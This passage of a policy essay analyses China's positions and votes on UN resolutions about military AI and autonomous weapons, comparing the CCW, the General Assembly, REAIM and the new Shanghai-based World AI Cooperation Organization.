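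The forum therefore seems to matter more to China than the sponsors do. But China's vote does not show that it would accept the A Coruña recommendations if they came from the UN, because the resolution asked for much less. It set up a three-day meeting, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. It did not ask armed forces to keep audit trails or appoint an official for responsible AI. China may have voted for it because it came through the UN or because it required so little.

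Voting in favour was also easy. China joined 162 other states in the committee, and opposing the text would have put it alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2024 version, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its reversal gave China an opportunity to look like the more cooperative power. China is not among the seven states that Reaching Critical Will lists as having explained their votes on this resolution.

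Belarus's delegate argued for abstaining on the grounds that the text did not clearly define its main concepts and that states should use existing bodies, including the expert group on autonomous weapons. China might have been expected to agree, since it makes similar points about autonomous weapons and wants agreement on a definition of them before negotiations begin. But it evidently did not need a definition of military AI before agreeing to discuss it. The most likely reason is that definitions matter more to China when binding rules may follow.

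### Why China may have abstained on autonomous weapons

China explained its 2025 vote on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will, which lists the explanation but does not reproduce it. China's reasons therefore have to be inferred from the resolution and from what China has said elsewhere.

One possible reason is that China wants to keep the subject in the CCW and saw the Assembly as a rival forum. Russia made this argument in 2023, accusing the sponsors of trying to undermine what states had built under the convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The accusation had some basis. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments were frustrated with the CCW's expert group, which had made no notable progress after years of talks. The 2024 resolution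 then created talks in New York open to every UN member.

This explanation fits the 2025 text less well, because in it the Assembly supported the CCW, calling on the convention's members to finish the draft elements they were already working on. Just Security describes the 2024 and 2025 resolutions together as modest, since they provided for two days of consultations in New York and asked the expert group to complete its mandate. A government concerned only with protecting the CCW could have voted for the 2025 text.

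China may have abstained because of what was meant to follow the group's work. The Assembly wanted the elements completed "with a view to future negotiations", but China wanted agreement on a definition first. Abstaining suited that position because it neither endorsed moving to negotiations nor put China with the open opponents of a treaty.

Even a modest resolution keeps open another route to a treaty. Vestner and Cleobury predicted in Just Security that if the CCW did not agree to full negotiations, calls to pursue a treaty through the Assembly would be "loud". They note that binding rules are probably easier to adopt there because the Assembly does not require consensus. If the talks moved there, China would lose the veto that the CCW's consensus rule gives it. China has not cited this as its reason, but a state that wanted to keep its veto would have little incentive to strengthen the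 Assembly's role.

### Consensus and a say for every state

The best argument for negotiating in the CCW is that the states with the weapons have to agree to the result. A majority in the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations without them, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might mostly bind countries that had no such weapons.

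Supporters of the Assembly reply that the CCW has not bound the military powers either. A handful of them have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). This happened again in November 2026, when American and Russian opposition left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

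The CCW also fits poorly with China's demand that all states write the rules together and its objection to country blocs writing rules for themselves. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on the expert group's text in September 2026. Those countries are the convention's full membership, so at least 65 of the UN's 193 members are outside it. Delegates from those states can attend but have no part in the decision, and their governments can only accept or decline a treaty that CCW members agree on.

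China can answer that consensus protects small states inside the convention, and Luxembourg does have the same formal power to block a text as China. But the rule favours governments that want no new law. A state that wants to ban a weapon must persuade all 127 other members. Any one of them can block the ban, and if the talks fail, armies can continue to build the weapon.

China does not object to majority votes in general. In 2025 it and Russia sponsored a resolution on transparency in outer space, which the Assembly passed by 173 votes to 3, with the United States voting against. Another resolution, passed by 123 to 52, urged states to begin work based on the draft treaty on space weapons that China and Russia first submitted in 2008. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the draft does not define a space weapon, according to the United Nations' *First Committee,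 24th plenary meeting* (2025). If they are right, China asks for more precision before talks on autonomous weapons than it gave in its own space proposal.

The space resolutions do show that China is consistent about procedure. It co-sponsored a third one, which gives the Conference on Disarmament the main role in negotiating a space agreement. That body also works by consensus. China is willing to use a General Assembly majority to put a subject on the agenda, but it wants states to write the law in a body where it has a veto.

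From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group on information technology security was open to all member states and still agreed its final report by consensus. In November 2025 the First Committee approved the group's permanent successor without a vote, so China did not block it. A similar group on military AI would meet China's stated conditions better than either the CCW or REAIM, but it might be very slow. Iran's delegate told the committee that after 25 years of UN talks on information security, states still disagreed about how international law applies.

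### The Secretary-General's report and the exchanges of June 2026

The 2024 resolution requested a report from the UN Secretary-General, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it the Secretary-General's first report on the subject. The report summarises governments' submissions, including China's of April 2025 on its five principles, but does not commit any government to the summary. Russia contributed too, although it had voted against the resolution, so taking part is not strong evidence of support for a UN process.

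The Secretary-General also recommended that states establish a "dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with military AI comprehensively. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed something smaller, the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate explained that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches, and that the sponsors did not assume a fixed endpoint.

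Like a REAIM summit, the exchanges were open to all states as well as the Red Cross, universities, civil-society groups and companies. The agenda included existing and new proposals for rules, and "next steps", but delegates were not there to negotiate a text. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was to write a factual summary for the First Committee's session in autumn 2026.

Governments already disagreed about where the talks should lead. South Korea wanted states to unite around principles for responsible use. Russia and Belarus preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing body open to all member states. Russia also complained that nobody had settled the structure of the talks or the status of their final report. It feared a repeat of the New York consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, where in its view a few states had restated familiar positions. Iran wanted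 a comprehensive study before states decided whether new law was necessary, and opposed any monopoly on the technology. The United States had voted against holding the talks.

Shen Jian spoke for China on 15 June 2026. He called military AI an irreversible trend and repeated China's calls for prudence, human control of weapons and a consensus-based framework in which every state takes part. According to Fudan University's English summary, he also called for the UN to play "an appropriate role".

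The phrase "an appropriate role" is weaker than the position of China's ambassador Tan Jian, who said in The Hague in 2023 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The difference may come from the translation or the summary, and Shen's call for universal participation still points towards the UN. But the summary includes no request for a working group, no timetable and no support for the Secretary-General's proposal of a dedicated process, though it also includes no objection to any of these.

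That omission weakens China's case for preferring the UN. The exchanges, which China had voted to create, were the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, and the agenda invited proposals for what should follow. China had refused two REAIM documents because it wanted the UN to write the rules, so it had good reason to ask for a process that could do so. Shen may have supported one in the closing discussion or in private. On the public evidence, China has voted for UN talks and described the framework it wants, but has not pressed the UN to start building it.

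### The new organisation in Shanghai

China has also created an AI forum of its own. On 16 July 2026, a month after the Geneva exchanges, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be independent of the UN and based in Shanghai, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China evidently accepts that some cooperation on AI can take place outside the UN, and that a body can begin work without universal membership. The founding group was smaller than the 35 states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration. This is only indirect evidence about military AI, because the aims Xinhua reports are general, such as making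 AI beneficial, safe and fair, and neither include military uses nor rule them out. In October the foreign ministry invited more countries to join and stressed help for developing countries that want to build their own AI, as Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports. If the organisation keeps to that work, it will not compete with the UN or REAIM over weapons. Pakistan, at least, saw no conflict, since it endorsed the A Coruña declaration and then became a founding member in Shanghai.
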